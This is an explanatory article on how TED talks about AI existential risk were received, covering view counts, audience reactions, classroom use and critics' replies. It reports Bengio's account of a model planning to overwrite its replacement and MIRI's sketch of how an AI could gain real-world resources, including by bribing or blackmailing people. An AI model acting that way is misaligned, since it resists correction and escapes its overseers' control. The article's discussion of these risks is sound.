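# How TED talks on AI existential risk were received, and what influence they had

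## The talks and their view counts

TED is a nonprofit organisation that films short talks at its conferences, usually eighteen minutes or less, and puts them online for free. Since 2015 it has released several talks warning that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The best known are by Nick Bostrom (2015), Sam Harris (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) and Yoshua Bengio (2025). Harris's talk has passed six million views and Bostrom's four and a half million, both well above TED's average. It is much less clear how much influence these counts imply, because a view is one counted play of a video, which may be a repeat by the same person or stop before the end.

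### What the speakers argued

In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that, for AI, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same level of intelligence, far above the mouse and the chimpanzee, although most people picture them at opposite ends of the scale. A machine that reached the village idiot's level could therefore pass Einstein's moments later. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking, would pursue its goal very effectively, even if it was a bad one. In his cartoon example, an AI with the goal of making people smile takes over the world and wires electrodes into their faces. The control problem is how to make an AI act as its makers intend when it is more capable than they are. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve as much of this problem as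 they could in advance, and he was fairly optimistic that they would.

Sam Harris gave the talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* at TEDSummit in June 2016. Harris is a neuroscientist and bestselling author, not an AI researcher, and much of his talk concerns the audience's own reaction. He describes a failure of intuition: people who would dread a forecast of famine find it fun to think that AI may destroy them. His argument rests on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. He argues that machines far more competent than humans could treat them the way people treat ants, which they don't hate but destroy without a qualm when they want to put up a building.

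Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gave the six-minute talk *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* without slides and at a few days' notice. The video TED lists runs to ten and a half minutes because the host questioned him afterwards. Yudkowsky has worked since 2001 on shaping a powerful AI's preferences so that it does not kill everyone, and he told the audience he thought he had failed. Engineers normally learn from failures and try again, but he argued that the first serious failure with a system smarter than its makers would leave nobody alive to do so. He proposed an international ban on large AI training runs, which governments would enforce even at the risk of armed conflict, and said he did not expect it to happen.

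In April 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the people who built the technology, gave his own warning in *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025). He introduced himself as the most cited computer scientist in the world and dated his change of mind to January 2023, when he was trying out ChatGPT and realised that AI was progressing faster than he had expected. His main worry was agency, the capacity of an AI to plan and act by itself. He cited a measurement that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, and an experiment in which a model read that a new version would replace it and planned to overwrite that version with its own code and weights. He proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that seeks to understand, has no goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail on systems that have them. He also set out this proposal that month in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist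 AI Solution* (2025).

Bostrom and Harris asked audiences to imagine machines that did not exist. For timing, Bostrom cited a survey of AI experts whose median guess for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. Bengio could point to experiments on products his audience already used. Watching Bostrom's 2015 talk was therefore a rather different experience from watching Bengio's 2025 talk, regardless of how the views were counted.

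### The counts

TED shows a view count beside each talk on its site. A copy of Harris's page from 10 May 2024 shows 6,197,515 views. The best figure for Bostrom comes from a site that reposted TED's transcripts and data. The site does not date its counts, but its footer gives 12 January 2020 as the last update, so they are at least that old. It also has a count for Grady Booch's *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a reply in which the IBM scientist names Bostrom and calls such fears unfounded. VBQ Speakers' *The most popular TED Talks on Artificial Intelligence*, a ranking by a speakers' bureau, gives figures from TED's site in August 2023. The two usable YouTube figures come from a video-summary site that copied the listing for Harris's talk and a mirror that copied the listing for Bengio's.

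| Talk | Counter | Views | Date of snapshot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | TED's site | 6,197,515 | 10 May 2024 | TED's page for Harris |
| Harris | TED's site | 6.1 million | August 2023 | VBQ Speakers |
| Harris | TED's site | 5,024,015 | 12 January 2020 or earlier | Repost of Harris |
| Harris | YouTube | 3.7 million | June 2026 or earlier | Summary site's copy of Harris |
| Bostrom | TED's site | 4,632,705 | 12 January 2020 or earlier | Repost of Bostrom |
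| Booch (reply) | TED's site | 2,866,438 | 12 January 2020 or earlier | Repost of Booch |
| Bengio | YouTube | 238,445 | 11 June 2025 | YouTube mirror's copy of Bengio |

The table has no row for Yudkowsky's talk because no dated view count is available for it. The talk had been online for about a month when VBQ Speakers compiled its list, and it was not in the top 25, the last of which had 1,525,526 views.

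Harris's three readings from TED's site are worth putting in order. If the reposted figure is sound, about 81% of the views he had by May 2024 had arrived by January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. And between August 2023 and May 2024 his counter rose by less than 100,000. That was the year after Bengio and some 30,000 others had called for a pause in AI development, and after AI executives had signed a statement on extinction. Whatever brought the subject into the news in 2023, it did not send many people back to Harris's talk on TED's own site. (They may have gone to YouTube.)

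These view counts are high by the standards of TED's older catalogue. *Ted Talks*, an NYC Data Science Academy student project that scraped TED's site, found an average of about 2 million views per talk. Harris's talk has three times that many and Bostrom's more than twice, though a few big hits can pull such an average up, so the typical talk probably has fewer. In *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems*, Bostrom (2005) spoke at TED about large threats to humanity ten years before his AI talk. That video had 1,046,823 views in April 2024, less than a quarter of what the AI talk had reached at least four years earlier.

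The warnings look less exceptional when compared with other talks about AI. Maurice Conti's talk on AI as a design tool led VBQ Speakers' ranking with 7.4 million views. Harris came second, and Kai-Fu Lee's *How AI can save our humanity* came third with 4.1 million. Bostrom's talk would have placed third, but the bureau picked talks by their tags and did not include his. Two other talks on keeping advanced AI under control, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, had just over 1.5 million views each, about half of Booch's 2.9 million. So the subject alone did not guarantee a large audience, and a reassuring talk like Booch's could also attract one.

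Bengio's talk, with 238,445 views, did well for a 2025 TED talk. In January 2025, new uploads on TED's YouTube channel were getting between 17,000 and 29,000 views in their first week or so. His count is roughly ten times that, although his video may have had longer to accumulate views. Brainz Magazine's *Most Popular TED Talks of 2025 (Official Order)* puts him eighth of ten, in what appears to be the order of a playlist TED published. His count isn't directly comparable with Harris's, because the two come from different platforms and Harris's talk has had nine more years to accumulate views, so the gap between them isn't evidence that public interest has fallen.

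TED's site lists 6.2 million views for Harris's talk and YouTube lists 3.7 million, but TED's counter may already include the YouTube views. If it covers all platforms, the total is about 6.2 million. If it covers only TED's site, the two figures add up to about 9.9 million, plus podcast listeners. TED has pooled platforms before. Tubefilter's *TED Talks Gets 500 Million Views in 5 Years* (2011) reported a grand total in which YouTube supplied 14%, with the rest coming from TED's site, iTunes, Hulu and various devices. That total was for the whole organisation, though, so it does not show what the counter for a single talk includes. It is safer to quote one platform's figure and name the platform.

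YouTube (2026) changed its definition of a view on 24 August 2026 and now counts one from the first frame, even when the video plays only because a cursor is hovering over its thumbnail. The older measure, which required a click or a few seconds of watching, continues under the name "engaged view". PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) notes that YouTube mentioned no restatement of past counts, so a total read today mixes the two kinds of view without separating them. Both YouTube figures in the table predate the change.

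### What a view leaves out

A view count does not show who watched a talk or how many people did. PPC Land points out that three people watching one television count as one view, while one person who watches three times can count as three. TED itself has only partial information about its audience, since its *Privacy Policy* (2025) states that it has no direct access to the personal information of people who use its YouTube channel or podcasts. Scientific American's *The Impact of TED Talks* reports researchers' complaint that very little is known about the TED audience, beyond web-traffic data suggesting that people aged 18 to 24 and people in graduate school are overrepresented on the site.

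Nor does a count show how long anyone stayed. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to allow for this when they compared YouTube channels about AI risk. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing its cost-effectiveness sums.) Their basic unit is the viewer-minute: views, multiplied by the length of the video, multiplied by the average share of it that people watch. For Harris, with 6.2 million views of a talk lasting 14.5 minutes, and one third watched on average, the sum is

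6.2 million × 14.5 × 1/3 ≈ 30 million viewer-minutes.

The one-third figure is an assumption. Abramovitch and Chen chose 33% as their default after talking to YouTube creators, and TED's audience may behave differently. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, objected in the comments that viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but an average of 12% of his most viewed podcasts. Those rates would give Harris's talk between 11 and 36 million minutes watched, with the upper end more plausible because the talk is short.

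A viewer who watched one third of a talk, the average, would have missed much of its argument. Harris's talk runs 14 minutes 27 seconds, and someone who left a third of the way through would have heard about the ants but only the first of the three assumptions. By the timings in Amara's subtitles, a third of Bostrom's talk is over at about 5:30, and the scale from village idiot to Einstein begins at 5:58. The phrase "control problem" does not come up until the last minute or so. The average could also be one third if one person in three watched the whole talk and the others left at once, and an audience like that would have learned very different things from one in which everyone left a third of the way through.

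Harris's total of about 30 million viewer-minutes looks smaller beside Abramovitch and Chen's own comparisons. By their figures, a single 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl reached 120 million people, which makes 60 million viewer-minutes, twice Harris's total. They also estimated about 31.6 million for the whole output of Robert Miles, who has spent some ten years explaining AI safety on YouTube. By this measure, Harris's one talk is worth roughly as much as Miles's decade of work or half the advertisement, which is implausible.

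Abramovitch and Chen adjust viewer-minutes by multiplying them by three factors: the importance of the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the person doing the calculation agrees with that message. The last factor ranges from −1 to 1, so someone who thinks Harris's warning is harmful would count all thirty million minutes against him. They rated Miles's audience highly because nearly everyone they asked named him first among AI safety YouTubers, and a few said they had careers in the field partly thanks to his videos. These answers are better evidence of influence than any view count, but they are an input to the formula, not a result of it.

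Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, made the more basic objection that watch time is the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. He gave the example of a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that spent its whole length urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A polished film that a much larger channel made with the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believed, from talking to the people involved, that it led to far fewer emails. He proposed measuring successful calls to action per view instead of minutes watched.

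On that measure the older TED talks would score very low. Harris said he had no solution except to recommend that more people think about the problem, and Bostrom's request was really addressed to researchers. But the objection applies only to videos meant to prompt action, and Trazzi himself repeats Chen's point that a video can also work by introducing people to a topic. He also grants that some videos may be the first step in a career change that takes years. A student who learned of the control problem from Bostrom in 2015 and began working on it in 2020 would add only one view to TED's figures.

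## Reactions in the hall, on forums and in classrooms

Some viewers left a record of their reactions to the talks by raising a hand, posting a comment or writing something for a class. These reactions are more informative than view counts, but they come from conference guests, forum regulars and students, who are not typical of the audience. Most are also subject to self-selection bias, because people chose whether to watch, comment or answer. For example, someone who found Harris dull and closed the tab would appear only in the view count.

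### In the hall

TED held its 2023 conference in Vancouver that April, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reports that most people in the audience raised their hands to say that AI excited them, and most did so again to say that it scared them. Some people must have raised their hands both times, but perhaps not many. If 60% of the audience was excited and 60% was scared, anywhere from 20% to 60% could have been both.

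Axios does not connect the show of hands to Yudkowsky's talk, and the audience may have been reacting to other talks. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had ChatGPT suggest a meal, draw up the shopping list and tweet it. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, urged the United States and its allies to adopt military AI faster than their adversaries. Someone could have left scared of AI without thinking much about extinction.

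People who watched the recording of Yudkowsky's talk describe uneasy laughter during it and a standing ovation afterwards, but they disagree about why the audience laughed. One thought people were laughing to relieve a worry that they could not ignore and did not want to act on. Another thought the laughs came where a TED talk would normally have a joke, and that Yudkowsky had had no time to practise pausing for them. He drew at least one laugh deliberately, by pulling a stupid face while agreeing that the machines would be smarter than he was. The ovation gave one viewer hope, while another found it disturbing that people would applaud such a warning so warmly. The ovation doesn't show that the audience agreed that everyone is going to die, since people may have stood because he was plainly frightened and honest about it.

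After the talk, the host asked Yudkowsky how an AI could get out of the internet and command resources in the real world, and why it would want to when it has no envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered that almost any open-ended goal would lead an AI to use more and more material, which could kill everyone as a side effect. The host then asked whether he thought anything was justified to stop this. He said that he had not proposed violence by individuals and that it would not work. So after six minutes on how AI could end the world, the host still thought the audience needed to hear what means and motive an AI would have.

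### On forums

Many members of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, took AI risk seriously long before TED did. They tended to judge the talks by how well they promoted the cause.

One reader liked Bostrom's talk in 2015 but found it less polished than TED talks often are. This reader thought Bostrom could come across as an ivory-tower philosopher because the talk didn't indicate how to solve the problem or that anybody was already working on it. Another thoroughly enjoyed the talk and admired how Bostrom had separated the people working on safety from the people building AI, since that gave the audience no reason to oppose him. The second reader worried, though, that treating superintelligence as inevitable might lead people to hear the talk as fantasy.

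These readers already knew the subject, and the most detailed comment was about a gap in Bostrom's argument. He spends about two minutes explaining why nobody should count on being able to switch a superintelligence off or keep it in a sealed box. The commenter wanted him to add that even a perfect box would not be enough, because somebody else could build a dangerous AI and release it on purpose. Someone replied that this was another reason to solve the control problem, but not the main one.

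Yudkowsky's talk reached the forum early, because a TEDx channel in India posted the recording before TED did and then took it down. TEDx events are organised locally by volunteers under licence and have a lower reputation. One reader who took the video for a TEDx talk called it perhaps the worst they had seen. Others regretted that the mix-up would damage the talk's credibility.

The main dispute was about Yudkowsky's manner. A reader who credited him with bringing them into the field called him a poor public speaker and feared that he was polarising opinion about AI. As evidence, the reader said that critics kept bringing up his statements with obvious irritation, but did not do this with other prominent people who had given warnings, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. Somebody objected that this comparison had no control, since the most outspoken person may draw the most anger whatever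 their tone. Another reader thought the lack of polish helped, because Yudkowsky looked like a scientist warning of disaster who did not care about his status, whereas a smoother speaker might have seemed to have an ulterior motive. The first reader partly conceded, agreeing that this talk, unlike Yudkowsky's earlier appearances, had not sounded condescending.

Both sides were guessing how outsiders would react, although one participant regularly spoke to some. This person gave talks to teachers about ChatGPT and ended each with a few words on AI risk. The participant believed that most of these listeners did not care about existential risk or did not understand it, but that a few became more aware of it. The same participant thought Yudkowsky was too deep in his own line of thinking to communicate well with newcomers.

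Harris's talk met more scepticism on Physics Forums, a science and engineering discussion site. Bernhardt's thread about it, *Destined to build a super AI that will destroy us?*, ran to at least 68 posts. The thread dates from autumn 2016, since one member mentions the pound's sharp fall on 7 October as having happened the day before.

Much of the argument was about the burden of proof. Filip Larsen, a software engineer, asked for a technical argument ruling out the danger. A member called Boing3000 replied that it was up to Harris to prove his case, accused him of making a business of fear, and dismissed the first of his three assumptions, that intelligence is information processing, as meaningless. Boing3000 also argued that an endlessly growing intelligence would break the first law of thermodynamics. Larsen answered that a human brain runs on about 50 watts, so the limit energy places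 on machine intelligence may be much higher than today's computers suggest.

Another member, jack action, asked for the probability that humanity would get lost to technological complexity and AI. Jack action's answer was near 0.0001%, while Larsen picked 90% from a short list of options. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Larsen was mainly worried that people would keep building systems too complex to control, and he added that the thread had not yet agreed on what "lost" meant.

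Jack action also asked why a smarter machine would get rid of humans, when humans don't get rid of ants for being dumber. In his talk, Harris had used ants to make the opposite point, that a machine could endanger humans just by being indifferent to them.

Bernhardt's thread later moved from superintelligence to automation that nobody fully understands. One member thought a single all-powerful computer very unlikely and was more concerned about companies handing decisions on trading, prices and staffing to software. Larsen brought up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research paper on accidents in machine learning, but Boing3000 was unimpressed because robot vacuum cleaners did not seem risky. Harris's talk led some of these people into a long argument about AI, mostly about risks he had barely mentioned.

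### Comments under the videos

Nobody appears to have studied the comments on the AI-risk talks, but research on comments under TED videos in general gives some idea of what such a study could find.

*A Community of Curious Souls* (Tsou, Thelwall and colleagues, 2014) classified 595 comments on science and technology talks, about half from TED's own site and half from YouTube. On TED's site, 72.7% of comments engaged with what the speaker had said, compared with 56.7% on YouTube. The difference came mainly from people who repeated the speaker's key points. On both sites, around 8% of comments discussed the talk in order to disagree with it. About 6% of the YouTube comments insulted another commenter, compared with fewer than 1% on TED's site.

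In a second sample, of 5,854 early comments on talks by 196 speakers, comments on TED's site were again more positive than those on YouTube. Tsou and colleagues suggest that self-selection may explain this. People had to register with TED to comment on its site, so those who did probably liked TED already, while YouTube users could come across a talk by chance. Praise for Bostrom on TED's site would therefore be weak evidence that he had persuaded the general public.

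Commenters talked more about the speaker when the speaker was a woman or a non-academic. Comments about the speaker made up 15.3% of the total for women and 9.8% for men, and those about women were both more often positive and more often negative. The share of comments about the talk itself was 73% for both. For non-academics, 14.6% of comments were about the speaker, compared with 10.5% for academics. Going by these averages, Harris and Yudkowsky should have drawn somewhat more comments about themselves than Bostrom or Bengio, but the comparison is loose because many of the non-academics in the sample may have been musicians and other celebrities.

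*Public comment sentiment on educational videos* (Veletsianos, Kimmons and colleagues, 2018) used a program to score the emotion in a much larger sample, about 700,000 comments and replies from two YouTube channels, TEDx Talks and TED-Ed, which makes animated lessons. It did not cover TED's main channel. About 63% of the top-level comments showed no negative emotion, half showed no positive emotion, and only 0.6% were extremely negative. Replies were more neutral under talks by men than under talks by women, and more neutral still under animated videos.

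Two of their other results limit how far a comment section can be read as an opinion poll. Replies tended to take on the tone of the comment they answered, so one angry post can produce a run of negative replies that don't reflect separate judgements of the talk. And 92.8% of commenters had posted on only one or two videos, so comments usually record a person's opinion at a single moment and cannot show whether it changed.

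Reusing the same data, Motnikar found in *Comment sentiment associations with linguistic features of educational video content* that live talks with a higher proportion of words about death, which a talk on extinction is likely to use, drew more negative comments (a correlation of magnitude 0.44, and 0.53 for male speakers). But the scoring program cannot tell who or what a negative comment is aimed at. In Motnikar's example of a video about suicide, a personal attack on the speaker could score the same as a viewer's account of their own depression. Similarly, "this man is a fraud" and "this man is right and we are all doomed" could both count as negative reactions to Harris, though only the first rejects his argument.

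Gloom may also limit a talk's audience. In *Affect in science communication*, Fischer, Jeitziner and Wulff (2024) compared the language of TED talks with how they performed on YouTube, and found that more positive language went with more views and likes and a less polarised response. The amount of emotional language was linked even more strongly to popularity, however, so a frightening talk's intensity may win back some of the viewers its subject puts off. These are correlations across many talks, and a single talk can depart far from them, as Harris's did by drawing a large audience.

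The study closest to this subject is *Rage against the machine?* (Schwarz and Unselt, 2024), which covers YouTube videos about AI from 2018. It sorts the videos by how much threat they attributed to AI and how much efficacy they conveyed, roughly the sense that people can do something about the threat. The most common videos either balanced the two or presented no threat, and were mostly positive or neutral about AI. Bostrom's and Harris's warnings were unlike most of these videos. The LessWrong reader who complained that Bostrom's talk gave no sign of a solution was in effect describing high threat and low efficacy.

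### In classrooms

Teachers have used the talks since 2015, the year Bostrom's came out. That autumn, *Minds, Robots, and the End of Humanity*, the description of a first-year seminar at Manchester University in Indiana, pointed students to his talk and his book *Superintelligence*. The 2016 version still included the talk. The seminar's first stated aim was to make students stronger and more confident writers.

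A 2017 Roanoke College assignment, *The Singularity and Superintelligence*, required students in a course called "Living an Examined Life" to watch Bostrom's talk and another TED talk, *Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*. They then had to summarise each talk in one sentence, describe one similarity and one difference, and write a question for class discussion. To do this well, students would need to understand Bostrom's main point, but they would not have to agree with it.

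Academic English UK's *Losing control of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* turns Harris's talk into a listening test for advanced learners of English, with true-or-false questions, gaps to fill, a table to complete and summaries. Academic English UK's *TED TALKS AI Listening Worksheets* (2026) describes the publisher's general method, in which students predict the content from the title, listen twice, take notes and answer questions in a lesson of up to two hours. This sample pack also includes discussion questions about students' own opinions. Its five talks are newer, cover subjects such as consciousness and jobs, and include none of the four best-known warnings.

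If a teacher plays Harris's talk twice to a class of twenty, TED's counter gains at most two views. The students have spent a combined 580 minutes listening, but the viewer-minutes formula, which assumes people watch a third of a video, gives about ten. View counts therefore understate classroom use by an unknown amount, because nobody seems to have counted how many classes have watched any of the talks. Lesson plans don't help much either. Kialo Edu's *Knowledge and Technology* (2025), for instance, has students weigh the arguments in a short debate or TED clip about AI ethics, which need not be about extinction.

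These documents all record what teachers assigned, not what students learned. *When computers become smarter than us* (2017), a post on a University of Southampton blog, gives a glimpse of what a student might take from a talk. The post, probably by a student, embeds Bostrom's talk and responds to it. The writer wrongly reports that Bostrom believes people have a core desire to develop AI until it kills them, and that part of the human mind wants this to happen. Bostrom worried that people would build a machine with a badly chosen goal by mistake. But the writer understood his point that nobody can easily switch off a system they have come to depend on, and applied it to Google Maps, spam filters and Facebook.

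## How researchers and journalists answered the talks

Most of the published criticism of these ideas responds to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, a year before his talk, rather than to the TED talks. The sceptics Grady Booch, Maciej Cegłowski and Oren Etzioni all criticised the book. Replies to the talks themselves came mainly from journalists, many of them covering TED's conferences. Bostrom's talk is a short version of his book, so most objections to the book also apply to the talk, but they aren't evidence that the talk prompted them.

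### Booch's TED talk

TED had put Booch's *Don't fear superintelligent AI* online by 17 February 2017. Booch cites *Superintelligence* but doesn't mention the 2015 talk, so his talk, too, is a reply to the book.

Booch was working on an AI for a crewed mission to Mars. A signal from Earth takes 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, which is too long for controllers in Houston to handle an emergency. He therefore wanted an onboard AI much like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but one that would not kill the crew. He thought this would be safe because engineers teach such systems instead of programming them. To teach a machine to recognise flowers, he shows it thousands of flowers of the kinds he likes. He argued that an AI legal assistant that learns the law would also absorb the mercy and justice in it.

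Booch was right that AI would be taught, since companies now train it on enormous numbers of human examples. Bostrom had already proposed something similar. In Amara's transcript of his 2015 talk, he calls it hopeless to write out everything people care about, and suggests building an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what they value. He adds that this won't happen automatically, and that the AI must also be motivated to act on those values, even in situations where nobody has tested it. A machine could learn which flowers Booch likes without being motivated to give him any. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* shows that Yudkowsky raised the same problem in 2023. He argued that rewarding a system with a thumbs up for good results doesn't produce a mind that still wants nice things once it is smarter than its trainers.

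Booch also gave an odd account of Bostrom's argument, in which a system with an insatiable thirst for information eventually discovers that it has goals contrary to human needs. In the examples from Bostrom's talk, people give the system its goal but specify it badly. Teaching the system might prevent the danger Booch described, but Bostrom expected people to make mistakes in the teaching itself.

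Booch also argued that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He said HAL could threaten its crew only because it controlled the whole ship. A superintelligence would need control of the whole world to threaten humanity, and nobody is building an AI that directs the weather or the tides. Such a machine would also have to compete with human economies for resources. He added that "we can always unplug them".

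In his talk, Bostrom had already answered the point about unplugging. He said people may depend on a system too heavily to turn it off, and asked where the off switch to the internet was. He also asked why chimpanzees had never flicked the off switch to humanity, though they had reasons to. His answer was that humans foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better. Booch's joke doesn't answer this argument, but the chimpanzee comparison has a weakness. Chimpanzees did not design humans, whereas engineers can build in safeguards before a machine can resist them. In the experiment Bengio described in 2025, a model far short of superintelligence planned to overwrite its replacement. That counts against Booch's confidence, although planning to avoid replacement is much easier than succeeding.

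### Cegłowski's lecture

Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked the book in a lecture in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and posted the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, in 2017.

Like Booch, Cegłowski doubted that intelligence gives much power over the world. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well Hawking understood cats, and that an AI on a server would also have only words to work with. MIRI replied that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers and hire people to do physical tasks. People are also easier than cats to persuade, bribe or blackmail. This at least partly answers Booch's distinction between knowing and doing, because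 it shows how an AI could act without a body. The AI would still have to get past anyone who noticed and tried to stop it.

They also disagreed about what goals a machine would have. Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could have a very simple aim, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Cegłowski thought complex minds would have complex motives, so the machine would be more likely to write poems about paper clips than to destroy humanity. MIRI compared the machine to a corporation, which can be elaborately organised and still aim only to maximise its value. If a machine ranks its plans by how many paper clips each will produce, it will build a factory rather than write a poem.

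Cegłowski's best example of intelligence without ambition was his old roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. MIRI agreed that humans are not maximisers and that engineers may therefore be able to build AI with limited ambitions. But it said they would have to work out how, and that commercial incentives favour systems that do more.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a related objection in 2015, in answer to a general question about thinking machines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes his remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom would agree, since his talk relies on the idea that an intelligent machine need not have worthwhile goals. Pinker concluded that a smart machine need not want to dominate anyone. Bostrom would reply that a machine could seek control without any desire to dominate, because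 control of the world is useful for many other goals, including making people smile.

Cegłowski's argument from the AI of 2016 has aged badly. He said that AI's successes at the time came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that these networks did not work in the way the superintelligence scenario needed. MIRI answered that it was worth preparing even if smarter-than-human AI was not imminent, and added that Cegłowski might be wrong. He was largely right about the method, but it has taken AI much further than his lecture suggested, and by 2026 nobody can reasonably dismiss the problem on the grounds that machines show little intelligence. The dispute about goals is harder to settle. MIRI listed five beliefs and wrote that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's view. The first was that an AI can grow in power without growing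 in benevolence, which greater capability alone doesn't prove or refute.

Cegłowski also made an argument that did not depend on the technology. He said that if people in robes come to the door with an ironclad case that a UFO is on its way, their robes are a good reason to doubt them. He thought believers in superintelligence showed similar signs of a cult, including an apocalypse, a promise of immortality and a need for money. MIRI objected that this test would also reject strange claims that are true. It pointed out that people would have lost a bet against the Wright brothers if they had made it because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly. That is a good reply for people who can check the engineering, but most viewers of a 15-minute TED talk can't, and Cegłowski's caution makes more sense for them.

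### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March 2016 the main professional association for AI researchers sent one anonymous question to 193 of its fellows. It quoted the definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty replied:

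| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline that said experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

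Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's figures would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

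They were right about what the survey could show. Twenty-five years from March 2016 is March 2041, and the experts Bostrom cited in his talk had given a median of 2040 or 2050 for human-level AI, so someone could accept both sets of figures and still be worried. But the 15% result doesn't show that most experts expected a catastrophe, because it combines a bad outcome with an extremely bad one. In his response of 2 November, Etzioni mostly avoided the dispute. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data.

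Etzioni disagreed mainly about timing. He told Inverse that AI systems routinely failed an eighth-grade science test, but that the danger was reasonable to consider over 50 or 100 years. He later proposed warning signs that human-level AI was close, which are summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to see what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered standard sets of Winograd schemas, and the systems of 2026 can easily pass an eighth-grade science test. Those examples no longer make superintelligence seem remote, though the forecasts that it will arrive after 2041 may still prove right.

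Researchers still argue over surveys like these. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries said what worried them most about AI. Their answers suggested that extinction was not their main concern, though many of them could still take the risk seriously. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, criticized a large survey with more alarming results for recruiting from the main technical conferences but not from those on AI ethics.

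### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Booch called worry about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction" from questions such as how to organise society when it needs less human labour. Cegłowski compared it to atomic scientists worrying so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were building nuclear weapons. Both were replying to Bostrom's book. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one academic praised the stories in Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books but warned that the easiest risk to talk about is not necessarily the greatest.

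The charge became more common after ChatGPT. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". MIRI had predicted the opposite in its reply to Cegłowski, where it said that attention to one kind of danger would probably draw attention to related ones.

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third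 about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, when they should have fallen if existential fears had crowded out others. The second study came closest to supporting the distraction charge. In it, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance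 after the researchers corrected for the many tests they ran, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide between dangers. It is weaker evidence about TED talks, because Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines, and a frightened speaker on a stage may affect people differently. Their experiments also don't address Cegłowski's version of the charge, that the people running the technology industry were distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise counts the result against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions have shifted their funding,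 expertise and regulatory attention.

Bostrom had the opposite fear. When a journalist asked him in 2015 about researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he worried that this interest would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

### In the press

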